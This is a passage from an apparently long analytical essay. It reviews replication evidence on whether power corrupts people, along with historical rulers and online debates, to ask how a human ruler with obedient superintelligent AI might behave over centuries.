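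In a second experiment, 42 students read about a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague emailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way of knowing. Students primed with power were more likely to think the friend would notice the sarcasm. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. In a third experiment, people primed with power made more mistakes in reading emotions from photographs of faces.

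Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the restaurant experiment as part of *Many Labs 3*, a project in which 20 research sites and an online sample ran the same set of studies. They consulted the original researchers on the design and tested 2,969 people. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). People who wrote longer essays about power, and so presumably thought about it more, did not show a larger effect.

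Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and adapted it for people online in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 means no difference. The percentages in the original study give an odds ratio of about 3.6.

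The first results could be so large partly because the samples were small. With 21 people in each group, a difference has to exceed about 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1, a significant result from an experiment of that size would overestimate it at least sixfold. Neither replication retested the result from the photographs of faces, but that result came from the same kind of prime.

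### Mirroring other people's actions

When someone watches another person move, the parts of the brain that would produce the same movement become more active. Researchers call this *motor resonance*, and some think it helps people understand one another. *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others* (Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi, 2014) tested whether power reduces it. According to The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014), the researchers randomly assigned 45 people to write about having power, lacking power or what they had done the day before. The participants then watched a person's actions while the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that controls movement. A stronger response in the hand muscles indicated more resonance. Those who wrote about having power showed less resonance than those who wrote about lacking it.

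The experiment didn't measure whether anybody cared about anyone else, although news reports presented it as evidence that power damages empathy. It had only about 15 people in each group. Obhi told the Rubin Museum that the method gives "a momentary readout" of how excitable the motor cortex is, which is very different from a lasting change in character.

*Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* (Farmer, Carr and colleagues, 2016) looked for a related effect on behaviour. People press a key faster with their index finger if they see someone else move the same finger, and more slowly if they see a different finger move. If power weakens mirroring, it should shrink this difference. Farmer and colleagues ran two experiments that varied power and three that varied status, meaning how much other people admire someone. They found no effect of power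 or status in any of the five, and their statistical tests favoured the conclusion that there was none.

Obhi's laboratory continued to find effects. *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019) compared 13 students who had more followers than accounts they followed with 14 who had fewer. When the students watched a hand squeeze a ball, the popular students' muscle responses fell by 26% from baseline and the other students' rose by 14%. But the study did not randomly assign students to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Farwaha and Obhi also acknowledge that direct evidence linking motor resonance to empathy is scarce. *Exploring Online and Offline Social Hierarchies* (Farwaha, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the same laboratory, found that richer and more powerful adults from the local community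 imitated others less, contrary to Farmer and colleagues' results.

Studies of reactions to others' pain come closer to what people ordinarily mean by empathy, and they disagree too. Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others’ Pain*, recorded electrical brain activity as people looked at pictures of others in painful and harmless situations. A power prime strengthened an early response to both kinds of picture, which suggests that the primed people were paying more attention, and it did not dull the response to pain. Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, reported on a conference poster that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies, though the effect depended on their personalities.

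Even where the powerful and the powerless differ, the difference may come from the powerless group. Galang and Obhi measured activity in the front of the brain after high-power, low-power and neutral primes. The low-power group differed from the other two, which did not differ from each other. People who depend on someone have good reason to watch that person closely. If powerlessness makes people unusually attentive, rulers may be as attentive to others as people normally are.

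### Rich people and rule-breaking

Wealth brings some of the independence that power does, so researchers have also studied whether rich people behave worse. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies. In two of them, observers in California judged drivers' social class from their cars. Drivers of more expensive cars were more likely to cut in front of other vehicles at a junction and to drive on when a pedestrian was waiting to cross. In the laboratory studies, people of higher class were more likely to take sweets meant for children, lie in a negotiation, cheat in a game to win a prize and approve of misconduct at work.

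All seven studies supported the hypothesis, which is suspicious in itself. If each study had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all seven would succeed only about 3% of the time (0.6^7), and even at 80% each, only 21% of the time. This suggests that some unsuccessful results went unreported or that the researchers had some freedom in how they analysed the data.

Jung et al. (2023) repeated both driving studies with larger samples and methods they had publicly registered in advance. They found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse, but caution that this doesn't disprove the general claim, since they were repeating field studies a decade later. FORRT's online record of replications has an entry, *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, that lists three attempts to repeat parts of the research. Two failed and one had mixed results. The mixed one tested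 the claim that attitudes to greed explain the difference between classes, and its four studies pooled with the original showed no such effect.

Other work points the opposite way. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) had envelopes misdelivered to homes in a Dutch city and found that rich households returned more of them than poor households did. They attributed much of this difference to the pressures of poverty and did not conclude that the rich were kinder. There are therefore no good grounds for assuming that wealth alone would make a ruler dishonest.

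### Deciding how much to take

Dividing money or prizes in an experiment is closer to what a ruler does. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, measured *moral identity*, or how important being fair, generous and compassionate is to someone's sense of self. They had 102 students write about either having power or an ordinary day. Each student then took up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

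Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students primed with power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power apparently made students with a weak moral identity more selfish and the others fairer. In a survey of 173 working adults, the link between feeling powerful and acting selfishly at work also depended on moral identity.

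This is the most encouraging experimental result for defenders of the ranking, but it is fragile. It relies on the same sort of writing task that had no effect in *Many Labs 3*. It also depends on power affecting two kinds of people differently, which is harder to establish than a simple difference between groups and needs many more than 102 participants. Nobody seems to have tried to repeat it in a large preregistered study.

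Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave leaders actual control over how much money they and their followers received. Leaders could choose an option that benefited the group or one that increased their own earnings while shrinking the total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or a wider range of options were more likely to abuse their position.

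The second experiment followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Honest leaders took less at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Abuse was highest among powerful leaders who also had high testosterone. The testosterone finding needs independent confirmation, because such interactions often fail to replicate. The finding about power rests on larger samples and real payments. But powerful leaders had options that others lacked, so some may have been no greedier than before and simply had more opportunities.

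No journal appears to have retracted any of these five main studies, but fraud has damaged the field. In 2011, Tilburg University suspended the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who had invented data for dozens of papers. He co-wrote several papers on power, including a much-cited one on power and hypocrisy. His co-authors may have collected sound data for some of them, but a reader who can't tell which data are real has no good reason to rely on any. Without these papers, the case that power makes people hypocritical is weaker, though many popular accounts still repeat the claim.

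### Heads of government and other officials

David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a neurologist, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson (2009) proposed in *Hubris Syndrome* that long periods of power can cause a personality disorder in people who did not have one before. They listed 14 signs, including contempt for advice, excessive confidence, speaking of oneself as "we", and a belief that one answers to history or God instead of to colleagues. To meet their criteria, a leader must show at least three signs, including one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. They excluded leaders whose behaviour might reflect another mental illness.

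Owen and Davidson studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and diagnosed hubris syndrome in Lloyd George, Chamberlain, Thatcher, Blair and George W. Bush. They expected the syndrome to be more likely the longer leaders held office and the fewer constraints they faced, and to fade once they lost power. If Owen and Davidson are right, a ruler who never loses power would not recover.

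The diagnoses rest on biographies and public behaviour, so hindsight may have biased them, as it may have biased the expert ratings of American presidents. Owen had also spent much of the 1980s opposing Thatcher. There was no comparison group of similar politicians who narrowly missed becoming prime minister, so it is hard to separate the effect of office from the effects of age, illness, fame and the kind of person who wins.

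In *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (2014), Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, including Owen, looked for a more objective sign of the syndrome by comparing the speech of Thatcher and Blair with that of John Major, whom Owen and Davidson had not diagnosed. Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more often as his time in office went on. But Thatcher and Blair used "we" relative to "I" more than Major did throughout their time in office, and a difference present from the start is more likely to reflect the person than the office. The study covered only three politicians, so it can't settle the matter.

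Close elections allow better comparisons, because politicians who barely win are probably much like those who barely lose, so any later difference between them is likely to come from holding office. Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, had Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost play games that measured reciprocity, the readiness to repay what others do for them. The winners showed more of it. Office therefore seems to have strengthened one of the moral values that Curry and colleagues found in most societies. But reciprocity also sustains bribery, and politicians who must win votes and trade favours have reasons to practise it that an unchallengeable ruler would lack.

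*The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compared the wealth that winners and runners-up in Indian elections had to declare. The winners' assets grew three to five percentage points faster each year, and the gap was wider for ministers and in more corrupt states. Officials may be using their position to enrich themselves, but this doesn't show that they become greedier, because the runners-up might have done the same if they had won.

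### Changed, revealed or preoccupied

Three explanations of what power does have competed in this research.

- *Power changes people.* Having control over others alters a person's feelings and moral standards, usually for the worse. In an experiment by the psychologist David Kipnis in 1972, students who could raise the pay of workers or fire them thought less of the workers' efforts, and wanted less contact with them, than students who could only use persuasion.
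- *Power reveals people.* A person with power no longer has to please anyone and can act on wishes that he or she already had. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) seated students either in a professor's chair or in the visitor's chair and let them divide a set of tasks with another student. In the professor's chair, students who were generally concerned about others took on more of the work, and students who cared more about getting a fair exchange left more of it for the other person.
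- *Power makes people attend to their own goals.* The psychologist Ana Guinote has argued that powerful people are better at ignoring whatever is irrelevant to what they are doing. They may overlook others without wishing them any harm.

These accounts make different predictions about a ruler with total power, depending on what he was like before he gained it.

| Account | Ruler who already cared about strangers | Ruler who cared only about his family |
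|---|---|---|
| Power changes people for the worse | His concern for strangers fades over the years | Even his concern for his family may fade |
| Power reveals people | He helps strangers on a scale he never could before | He gives his family everything and uses or ignores everyone else |
| Power makes people attend to their goals | He helps strangers if that is one of his projects, and may forget them otherwise | He harms outsiders mainly when they get in his way |

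The first account is the greatest threat to the ranking, because if power wears away attachment itself, the ruler's future would contain less and less of what the shared core was supposed to guarantee. Owen and Davidson's diagnoses and Bendahan and colleagues' finding about honest leaders fit this account, but neither study shows anyone losing the capacity for love. The experiments measured attention, imitation, fairness and greed, and a leader can misjudge his colleagues or take more than his share and still love his children.

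Under the revealing account, the ruler's original character is decisive, so the argument returns to the question of who gains power. DeCelles and colleagues' result and the experiment with the professor's chair both support this account, but both used small samples and mild reminders of power. If the account is right, power would neither remove any of the shared core nor add concern for strangers where there was none.

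The account based on goals has more mixed implications. A ruler intent on building a great city would need people to live in it and might pay close attention to what they wanted, while one intent on living forever might hardly think about other people. Inzlicht told The Varsity that everyone has the mental capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation. If so, power could leave a ruler's capacity for empathy intact while removing most of his everyday reasons to use it.

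The accounts can also be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. A new ruler might at first be free to act on his old wishes, then become absorbed in a project, and after decades of flattery be unable to imagine that he is wrong. Most experiments last less than an hour and can't distinguish these stages.

### From a writing task to decades of rule

Writing about a time when one had power does not give the writer power. A student might remember captaining a team or looking after younger children. *Many Labs 3* found no effect from this exercise, which shows that recalling such experiences does little to change people's ability to see another point of view. The result is much weaker evidence about someone who can imprison a critic, and no evidence about someone who has been able to do so for thirty years.

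Longer experiments don't give a clear answer. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to be guards or prisoners. Some guards humiliated the prisoners, and he ended the planned two-week study after six days. Many textbooks cited it as evidence that power quickly makes ordinary people cruel. In *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Le Texier used the project's archives to show that the experimenters had told the guards what effect they wanted and had supplied some of the harsh rules. Reicher and Haslam ran a similar study with the BBC, which they describe in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). Their guards were uncomfortable with authority and failed to act together, and the prisoners eventually broke the system down.

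Even a careful study lasting a year could miss a slow change. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of absolute rule removes 2% of a ruler's remaining concern for other people. After one year he would have 98% left, and few tests could detect the loss. After 50 years he would have 36% left (0.98^50), and after 500 years almost none. But the loss might just as easily happen in the first year and stop at 10%. A short experiment can't distinguish a loss that continues from one that levels off, and no ruler has lived long enough to show what happens over centuries.

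Power in the laboratory also has limits that absolute power lacks. Participants know that researchers are watching, that the rules forbid real harm and that they will soon be ordinary students again. If they behave selfishly even under these limits, a ruler without them might behave far worse. But participants also don't fear overthrow as past rulers did, and some writers expect secure power to improve people by removing that fear.

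AI would change some of the effects the experiments were designed to find. A ruler who had become bad at reading faces could ask a capable and honest AI what his subjects felt, and its answer would probably be more accurate than his own judgment had ever been. His mistakes about other people would then matter less than whether he wanted to ask. AI could also keep unwelcome facts from him if he preferred, and carry out his orders without any soldier or official telling him the results to his face. A president today can't easily avoid every such encounter, and no experiment has tested what happens to someone who can.

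## Whether cruel rulers would stay cruel once secure

No dictator has been safe from his own generals, and some writers think fear of them explains most of what dictators did. These writers distinguish *instrumental* cruelty, which is a means to something else, such as money, obedience or survival, from *intrinsic* cruelty, which a person wants for its own sake. If most tyranny has been instrumental, a ruler whom nobody could threaten would have much less reason for it, and the record of past dictators would make rule by a few secure humans look worse than it would be.

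### Backers and rivals

In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith gave the best-known account of tyranny as a way for rulers to survive. They assume that rulers want above all to gain power and keep it. No ruler can govern alone, so each relies on a *winning coalition*, the group whose support he can't do without. This coalition may include tens of millions of voters in a large democracy, but only a few hundred generals, police chiefs, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

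The cheapest way to keep a coalition loyal depends on its size. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on loyalty can give 500 backers $2 million each, which is worth far more to them than better schools. Split among 20 million voters, the same money comes to $50 each, so he will please them more with schools, roads and clean water. If a dictator spends the money on the public anyway, a rival can offer his backers a better deal.

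The ruler also benefits if his backers are easy to replace. If 500 backers come from a pool of 500,000 party members, and a rival would fill his coalition at random, a backer who helps that rival into power has a one in a thousand chance of a place in it. The backer will therefore stay loyal for fairly modest pay.

On this account, people who aren't unusually cruel can become tyrants. A dictator has to take money from the population to pay his backers, stop the population from organising, and get rid of anyone who could bid for his backers' support. Anyone too gentle to do these things loses power to someone who isn't. Dictators also have good reason to fear the people closest to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%),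 and popular uprisings removed 32.

Bueno de Mesquita applied the theory to Leopold II in a 2007 article. As king of the Belgians, Leopold had to work with a parliament, and during his reign Belgium limited child labour and gave all adult men the vote. He also owned the Congo Free State outright from 1885 to 1908. There he needed only a small number of officers and agents, who took hostages and killed people to make villagers gather rubber.

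A ruler with obedient AI would need almost no one's support to stay in power. This would remove a dictator's reasons to crush rivals, but also an elected leader's reasons to build schools. If dependence on others explains how rulers behave, we can infer little from their past cruelty or kindness about what they would do without it. India is an example of kindness that depended on accountability. In his debate with Herd, cousin_it pointed out that famines killed many millions of Indians under British rule and stopped after independence, which Amartya Sen has credited to elections and a free press. "Stopped" is slightly too strong, because a drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s probably caused many thousands of extra deaths, but nothing since has come close to the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around three million people. A ruler backed by AI would face only the elections and newspapers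 he allowed.

### Putin without the need to stay in power

*The Dictator's Handbook* is central to Habryka's argument in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. He thinks only a small minority of people are evil by choice, and that anyone leading a regime that depends on a small coalition has to buy off cronies and crush rivals, whatever he would prefer. Habryka therefore distinguishes between Putin as he is now with more power and Putin free to do what he actually wants. He doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of generals who plot against him.

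Habryka then asks what cruelty might remain, and takes hatred of particular enemies as the hardest case. A ruler who hated a man called Bob could keep him on Earth and torture him forever, and could do the same to thousands of others. But a ruler has a limited number of enemies, and there could be an enormous number of good lives elsewhere. The suffering would rival the good only if the ruler kept creating new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks this would take a rare mixture of hatred and unusual philosophical views, and he doubts that anyone able to win a contest for power would have it.

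This comparison assumes that enough happy lives can outweigh one person's endless torture. One commenter rejected that assumption and would rather have no future than create a new paradise with a single such victim. People who share this view won't be much reassured that a ruler has few enemies.

Even if the argument is right, it covers only a hypothetical case, while the ranking depends on what rulers would actually do. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman worried that if Putin gained total power, his extrapolated preferences would never come into play and something "much dumber" would happen. Habryka agreed that this was probably true of most worlds in which Putin ends up in power, and said his argument didn't apply to them. He was imagining a Putin who had a powerful and substantially aligned AI and would therefore avoid stupid mistakes.

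### Herd's case that security improves people

Herd makes that stronger claim in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. His argument has four steps.

1. People's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, and over time so does their character.
2. The struggle for power, with the risk of death or torture for the loser and his family, makes people worse. Power and corruption have gone together because power has always brought this struggle with it.
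3. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would get true answers to any question he asked, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.
4. Over decades or centuries he would hear criticism, think about it in safety, and grow kinder.

Herd claims that "secure power probably purifies". He expects most rulers eventually to give other people freedom and comfort while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. The early years might be worse, or merely silly, with everyone having to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a thousand years. But Herd thinks most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both are equally easy, and he doubts that anyone can keep up a grudge for centuries.

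Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single ruler at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. These are guesses, and he says his uncertainty is large. In the earlier example, with good futures worth 0.1 and cruel ones worth −1, the average turned negative once the chance of cruelty passed one in eleven (about 9%), which is within his range. But he expects good futures to be worth much more than 0.1. If they were worth 0.5, the average would turn negative only once the chance of cruelty passed one in three.

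Herd thinks reflection "purifies" a person's values in the sense of making them more consistent, which is good if those values favour other people on balance and very bad if they don't. He accepts that some people would prefer others to suffer and could still prefer it after careful thought. His optimism therefore depends on his belief that nearly everyone, including most clinical psychopaths, wishes others more good than ill.

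A commenter objected that many people today are almost completely safe from physical danger and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A dictator with the same worry might try to control culture and opinion to protect his reputation. Herd replied that this worry is much milder than the fear that a rival will torture one's family to death, and that the easiest way to be well thought of is to give people what they want. He conceded that being horrible wins some status contests with some audiences. Experiments on power don't test his claim, because none of the participants was ever secure for long.

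### Serfs, famines and frightened dictators

Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom in its last decades. He says that all his knowledge of the period comes from asking two AI models, but much of his account agrees with historians. He describes landowners who exploited their serfs because they were selfish and in debt, and who were seldom sadistic. By 1859 nobles had mortgaged about two-thirds of their serfs to state banks. In *Unfree Labor* (1987), the historian Peter Kolchin found that Russian lords put less effort into defending serfdom in print than American slaveholders put into defending slavery, as Herd also says. Steven Hoch's study of one estate, *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986), describes frequent whippings that served mainly to keep the serfs working, and heads of serf households who helped the bailiff control younger men.

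The exceptions matter more for the ranking. In 1768 a court found the Moscow noblewoman Darya Saltykova guilty of killing 38 of her serfs. Serfs had complained about her for years, but officials had ignored or punished them. In 1767 Catherine the Great had made it a crime for serfs to petition her against their owners. Saltykova was secure, at least against her victims, which gave her more freedom to torture them. Nobody knows how many owners were like her, because the law barred serfs from reporting them.

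Another commenter accepted Herd's account of motives but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter argued that people who would hurt others for a small profit or a little pleasure are what we ordinarily mean by evil, and that having a motive doesn't excuse them. Herd answered that the future would be good on average as long as the ruler had more empathy than sadism, and that profit would no longer matter to the ruler.

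Exploitation puts an upper limit on how much a person cares about his victims, but it doesn't show that he cares about them at all. By a rough calculation, a landowner who gains one rouble by imposing a loss of 100 roubles on his serfs must value their welfare at less than a hundredth of his own. If he values it at 1/200 of his own, he might become very generous once generosity cost him almost nothing. But his behavior is equally consistent with giving their welfare no value, or a negative one.

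Herd's second set of examples concerns ignorance. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the Communist Party chief in Ryazan, promised to triple his region's meat deliveries in one year. Khrushchev, who had pledged to overtake American meat production, publicised Larionov's promise. Local officials met the target by slaughtering breeding stock and dairy cows and buying meat elsewhere. Deliveries collapsed the next year, and Larionov killed himself. Herd also mentions Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which had been eating insects that damaged crops. Mao did correct this mistake, ending the campaign against sparrows in 1960 after scientists objected.

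The famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward fits Herd's view less well. Frank Dikötter estimates in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010) that at least 45 million people died, including some 2.5 million whom officials tortured or beat to death. Other historians give lower totals, but Dikötter's proportions support Herd's statement that mismanagement killed more than ten times as many people as malice. However, lack of information doesn't explain all of the mismanagement. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao about the failures of the Leap. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against people with similar doubts, and deaths rose to their peak in 1960. An honest AI would have told Mao what Peng told him. If Mao punished Peng because he feared for his position, he might have listened once he was secure, but if he did it because he couldn't bear to be wrong, he might not have.

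A commenter on Habryka's post argued that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared. Stalin had defeated his main opponents by the end of the 1920s, yet the secret police recorded about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk thinks Stalin wanted to destroy a supposed "fifth column" that might betray him in the coming war. On that view he killed to protect himself, but most of the threats were imaginary. Herd's argument therefore requires a ruler who feels secure, and a suspicious man might not believe an AI that told him nobody was plotting, especially if he wondered who had trained it.

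Other rulers became milder after they won. In 43 BC the future emperor Augustus joined two allies in publishing lists of political enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. After defeating his last rival, he ruled for more than forty years, usually with restraint, though he still executed some conspirators. The philosopher Seneca called this worn-out cruelty, not mercy. Either explanation would support the ranking, because a tired tyrant's subjects benefit from his restraint as much as they would from his kindness. But Augustus still needed the goodwill of soldiers and senators, so he was not fully secure.

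One commenter offered Lavrentiy Beria as a leader whose extrapolated preferences might be bad. His case shows that the same man can be cruel both as a means to power and for his own gratification. He ran Stalin's secret police for years. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, he arranged an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, and he banned torture in interrogations. He had apparently regarded much of the terror as a job that was no longer necessary. After his arrest that summer, women accused him of raping them. His rivals had reasons to discredit him, but many historians believe the accusations.

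A ruler who uses cruelty as a means to an end can also give sadists work. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild describes how officers in the Congo made soldiers produce a severed hand for each bullet they fired, to prove they hadn't wasted it on hunting. One officer, Léon Rom, used human heads to decorate his flower bed. Replacing such men with machines might be one of the clearest benefits of rule backed by AI, provided the ruler didn't order the machines to commit the same cruelties.

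One participant in the May 2026 discussion had looked at hereditary rulers who faced little pressure. The participant judged about half of them fairly good and thought the rest were controlled by the nobles around them. Someone else pointed out that people living under monarchies have often blamed advisers to avoid blaming the king. Russian peasants did this, and the historian Daniel Field argued in *Rebels in the Name of the Tsar* (1976) that they sometimes professed faith in the tsar because it protected them from punishment. The sample was also informal, so the estimate of half is weak evidence.

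### Domination and hatred as ends in themselves

Thane Ruthenis, the critic who preferred extinction to Putin's rule, objected that many people enjoy power over others in a way that adoration can't satisfy. Someone who enjoys terrorising people wants to be a tyrant, and safety would give him more opportunity. Another commenter claimed to know many such people, particularly among winners of scholarships whose interviews looked for leadership potential, and said they boasted of being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sport. This is an anecdote about ambitious students, and they may only have been boasting.

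A third commenter questioned Habryka's assumption that a taste for cruelty would stay small. The commenter thought that, just as people who love art want to keep discovering new kinds of beauty, people who love torture might want to explore new forms of it, or even create new kinds of goodness to ruin them. Habryka accepted that an active preference for torture would be a much harder problem for his argument than hatred of particular people. He put the chance that Putin has this preference at about 3%, because he thinks most stories about such leaders come from propaganda.

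If there is a 3% chance of a cruel future and a 97% chance of one worth 0.1, the average value stays positive unless the cruel future is worth less than about −3.2. That risk is acceptable to someone who thinks the worst suffering is only as bad as the best happiness is good, but not to someone who thinks it is many times worse.

Hatred often depends on false beliefs that an AI could correct. Habryka expects nearly everyone with an intact mind to want true beliefs about important matters. Ruthenis replied that a belief can create a value that outlasts it. A zealot who wants sinners to burn because God wills it may come to feel that a just world requires it, and could still want a hell after losing his faith. Another commenter added that a ruler with a superintelligence would be close to a god himself, so he would only need to believe that a god may permit hell.

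Participants in an earlier discussion argued over a survey in which about a tenth of respondents said they would create a hell if none existed. A sceptic noted that the share was the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and suspected that many of these respondents were joking. If so, the figure is weak evidence of what anyone really wants. The respondents had also done no special reflection before answering.

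The most detailed account of lasting hatred came from a commenter who thought Habryka had described hatred too intellectually. The commenter said that someone obsessed with Bob feels a need to hurt him more whenever they think of him. Once Bob's pain can't increase, they can satisfy the urge only by making more Bobs. Habryka answered that this sounded like a loop people would want to escape if they thought about it. The commenter replied that a man with such hatred would see that giving it up would spare Bob, and would therefore set up his own reflection so that he never gave it up.

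Another participant in these debates saw reason for hope because love seems to grow with knowledge in a way that hatred doesn't. It's easy to hate a stranger, but hating someone gets harder the more you learn about them. A ruler who stayed human and lived among other people for thousands of years might gradually come to care about more of them. A critic objected that a racist who surrounded himself with racist friends would learn more and more about them and nothing about anyone else. A ruler whose AI handled all his dealings with the outside world could live that way forever.

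### Fixing one's values before thinking about them

The May 2026 reply to Habryka imagined Hitler gaining complete knowledge and complete control over his own mind, and argued that his final values could depend on which came first. If the knowledge came first, he might discover that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, and give up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If the control came first, he might realise that learning could change him, see this as a threat, and make his hatred permanent before he learned anything.

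Putting knowledge first doesn't fully solve the problem, because a person who knows everything but reasons badly might still use his knowledge to defend what he already believes. He would need to become more rational first, which is already a change to his own mind. The writer guessed that 5% to 50% of people would still value others' suffering for its own sake after gaining such powers. The writer also worried about people who might destroy everything worth having out of sincere conviction, for example by making everyone mortal and of average intelligence because they believe death gives life meaning. One critic put the share who would want large-scale suffering at under 5%. The critic thought 5% to 50% might just be believable for people who would take revenge on particular enemies in an otherwise good world, but doubted that even this group was so large.

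Some replies challenged the story about Hitler. One pointed out that if he hated Jews only because he thought they caused harm, he would gain nothing by making the hatred permanent, and would be sacrificing what he really wanted to a means of getting it. This is a good argument about a perfectly rational Hitler, but people often can't tell which of their wishes are means, and a man who has built his life on a hatred may not be willing to find out. Another reply noted that Yudkowsky's original proposal considers the different orders in which a person might learn and change, and gives weight to what they have in common. That may rescue the idea of extrapolated preferences, but it doesn't help with a real ruler, who will learn and change in only one order.

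Herd thinks that few rulers would lock in their values, because doing so would mean giving up the freedom to change their minds. Participants in the May discussion could easily imagine religious people doing it to make sure they never lost their faith. One participant said he would want some protection himself, such as a rule that his future self must persuade his present self before removing certain limits. He feared that a single change might have a terrible side effect, or that thousands of small, reasonable changes might add up to a monstrous one. If a ruler accepted any change that kept 99% of his concern for others, 500 such changes would leave him with under 1% of it (0.99^500).

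Because a rule like this would make the ruler's present self the judge of any change to his values, it would prevent a cruel ruler from becoming kind as effectively as it would prevent a kind one from becoming cruel.

### A ruler who never asks

Herd expects much of a ruler's improvement to come from an honest AI adviser. He thinks the AI would flatter a ruler only if asked to, and that a strong-willed person would be ashamed to ask. But he concedes that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and might tell an AI to be sycophantic. In his debate statement, cousin_it argued that rulers would never accept a candid AI. He wrote that they have always wanted yes-men, and that the American government had recently demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. With a flattering AI, a ruler could come to see other people as less and less real.

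A commenter on that debate added that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve themselves because something has gone wrong in their lives and they can no longer distract themselves from it, but a superintelligence could supply distractions that never stopped working. The commenter argued that a three-year-old who got everything he asked for, and met no difficulty unless he requested one, would be unlikely to grow into the best version of himself. The commenter also thought Herd was assuming a small, constant chance each day that the ruler makes the request that leads to a good future.

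If the ruler has a constant daily chance p of asking, the chance that he has asked by the end of n days is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is about 97% after ten years. Any constant chance, however small, becomes a near-certainty given enough time. But if the daily chance starts at 0.1% and falls smoothly by half every year as the ruler grows more comfortable, all the daily chances add up to only about 0.53. The chance that he ever asks is then 1 − e^(−0.53), or about 41%, even if he lives for a million years.

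| Daily chance that the ruler asks | Within one year | Within ten years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 31% | 97% | Nearly certain |
| 0.001%, constant | 0.4% | 4% | Nearly certain |
| 0.1%, halving every ten years | 30% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 0.1%, halving every year | 23% | 41% | 41% |
| 0.1%, constant, with a 0.3% daily chance of a request that ends all further change | 19% | 25% | 25% |

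The last row reflects the commenter's point that the ruler might first ask for a different change to himself, one that leaves him never wanting to improve. If both chances stay constant, the chance that the good request comes first is its share of the total, 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3). After the first few years, a longer reign makes little difference.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the table leaves out anything that might prompt the ruler to reconsider, such as friends, children, boredom or a disaster. Habryka doubted that a man like Putin would stay the same for centuries, but a critic replied that a ruler could become much more intelligent without ever questioning his values, and might want to make them permanent.

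Asking an AI may also not be enough. The commenter on the debate suspected that Herd had mistaken his own idea of moral progress for the natural one. An AI could honestly tell a ruler that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian, and he might sincerely adopt whichever outlook it happened to recommend.

Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone to change their values. He argued that the average person already wishes others more good than ill, so a ruler need only tell his AI to make life better for people, in as much or as little detail as he likes. His essay makes a more complicated argument, that the long-term outcome will probably depend on decades or centuries of reflection and not on the values a ruler starts with. The simpler argument requires a ruler to care about strangers from the start, though not to ask for help improving his values. It also drops the idea that a ruler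 who doesn't care about strangers would come to do so over time.

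## What absolute rulers and the very rich have spent on art, family and others

Herd and his critics can only guess what a ruler would want once nobody could threaten him. Spending records are firmer evidence, because even people who can afford almost anything must choose what to buy. No past ruler was as free as one with obedient AI would be, but kings, dictators and billionaires have come closest.

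### Five rulers

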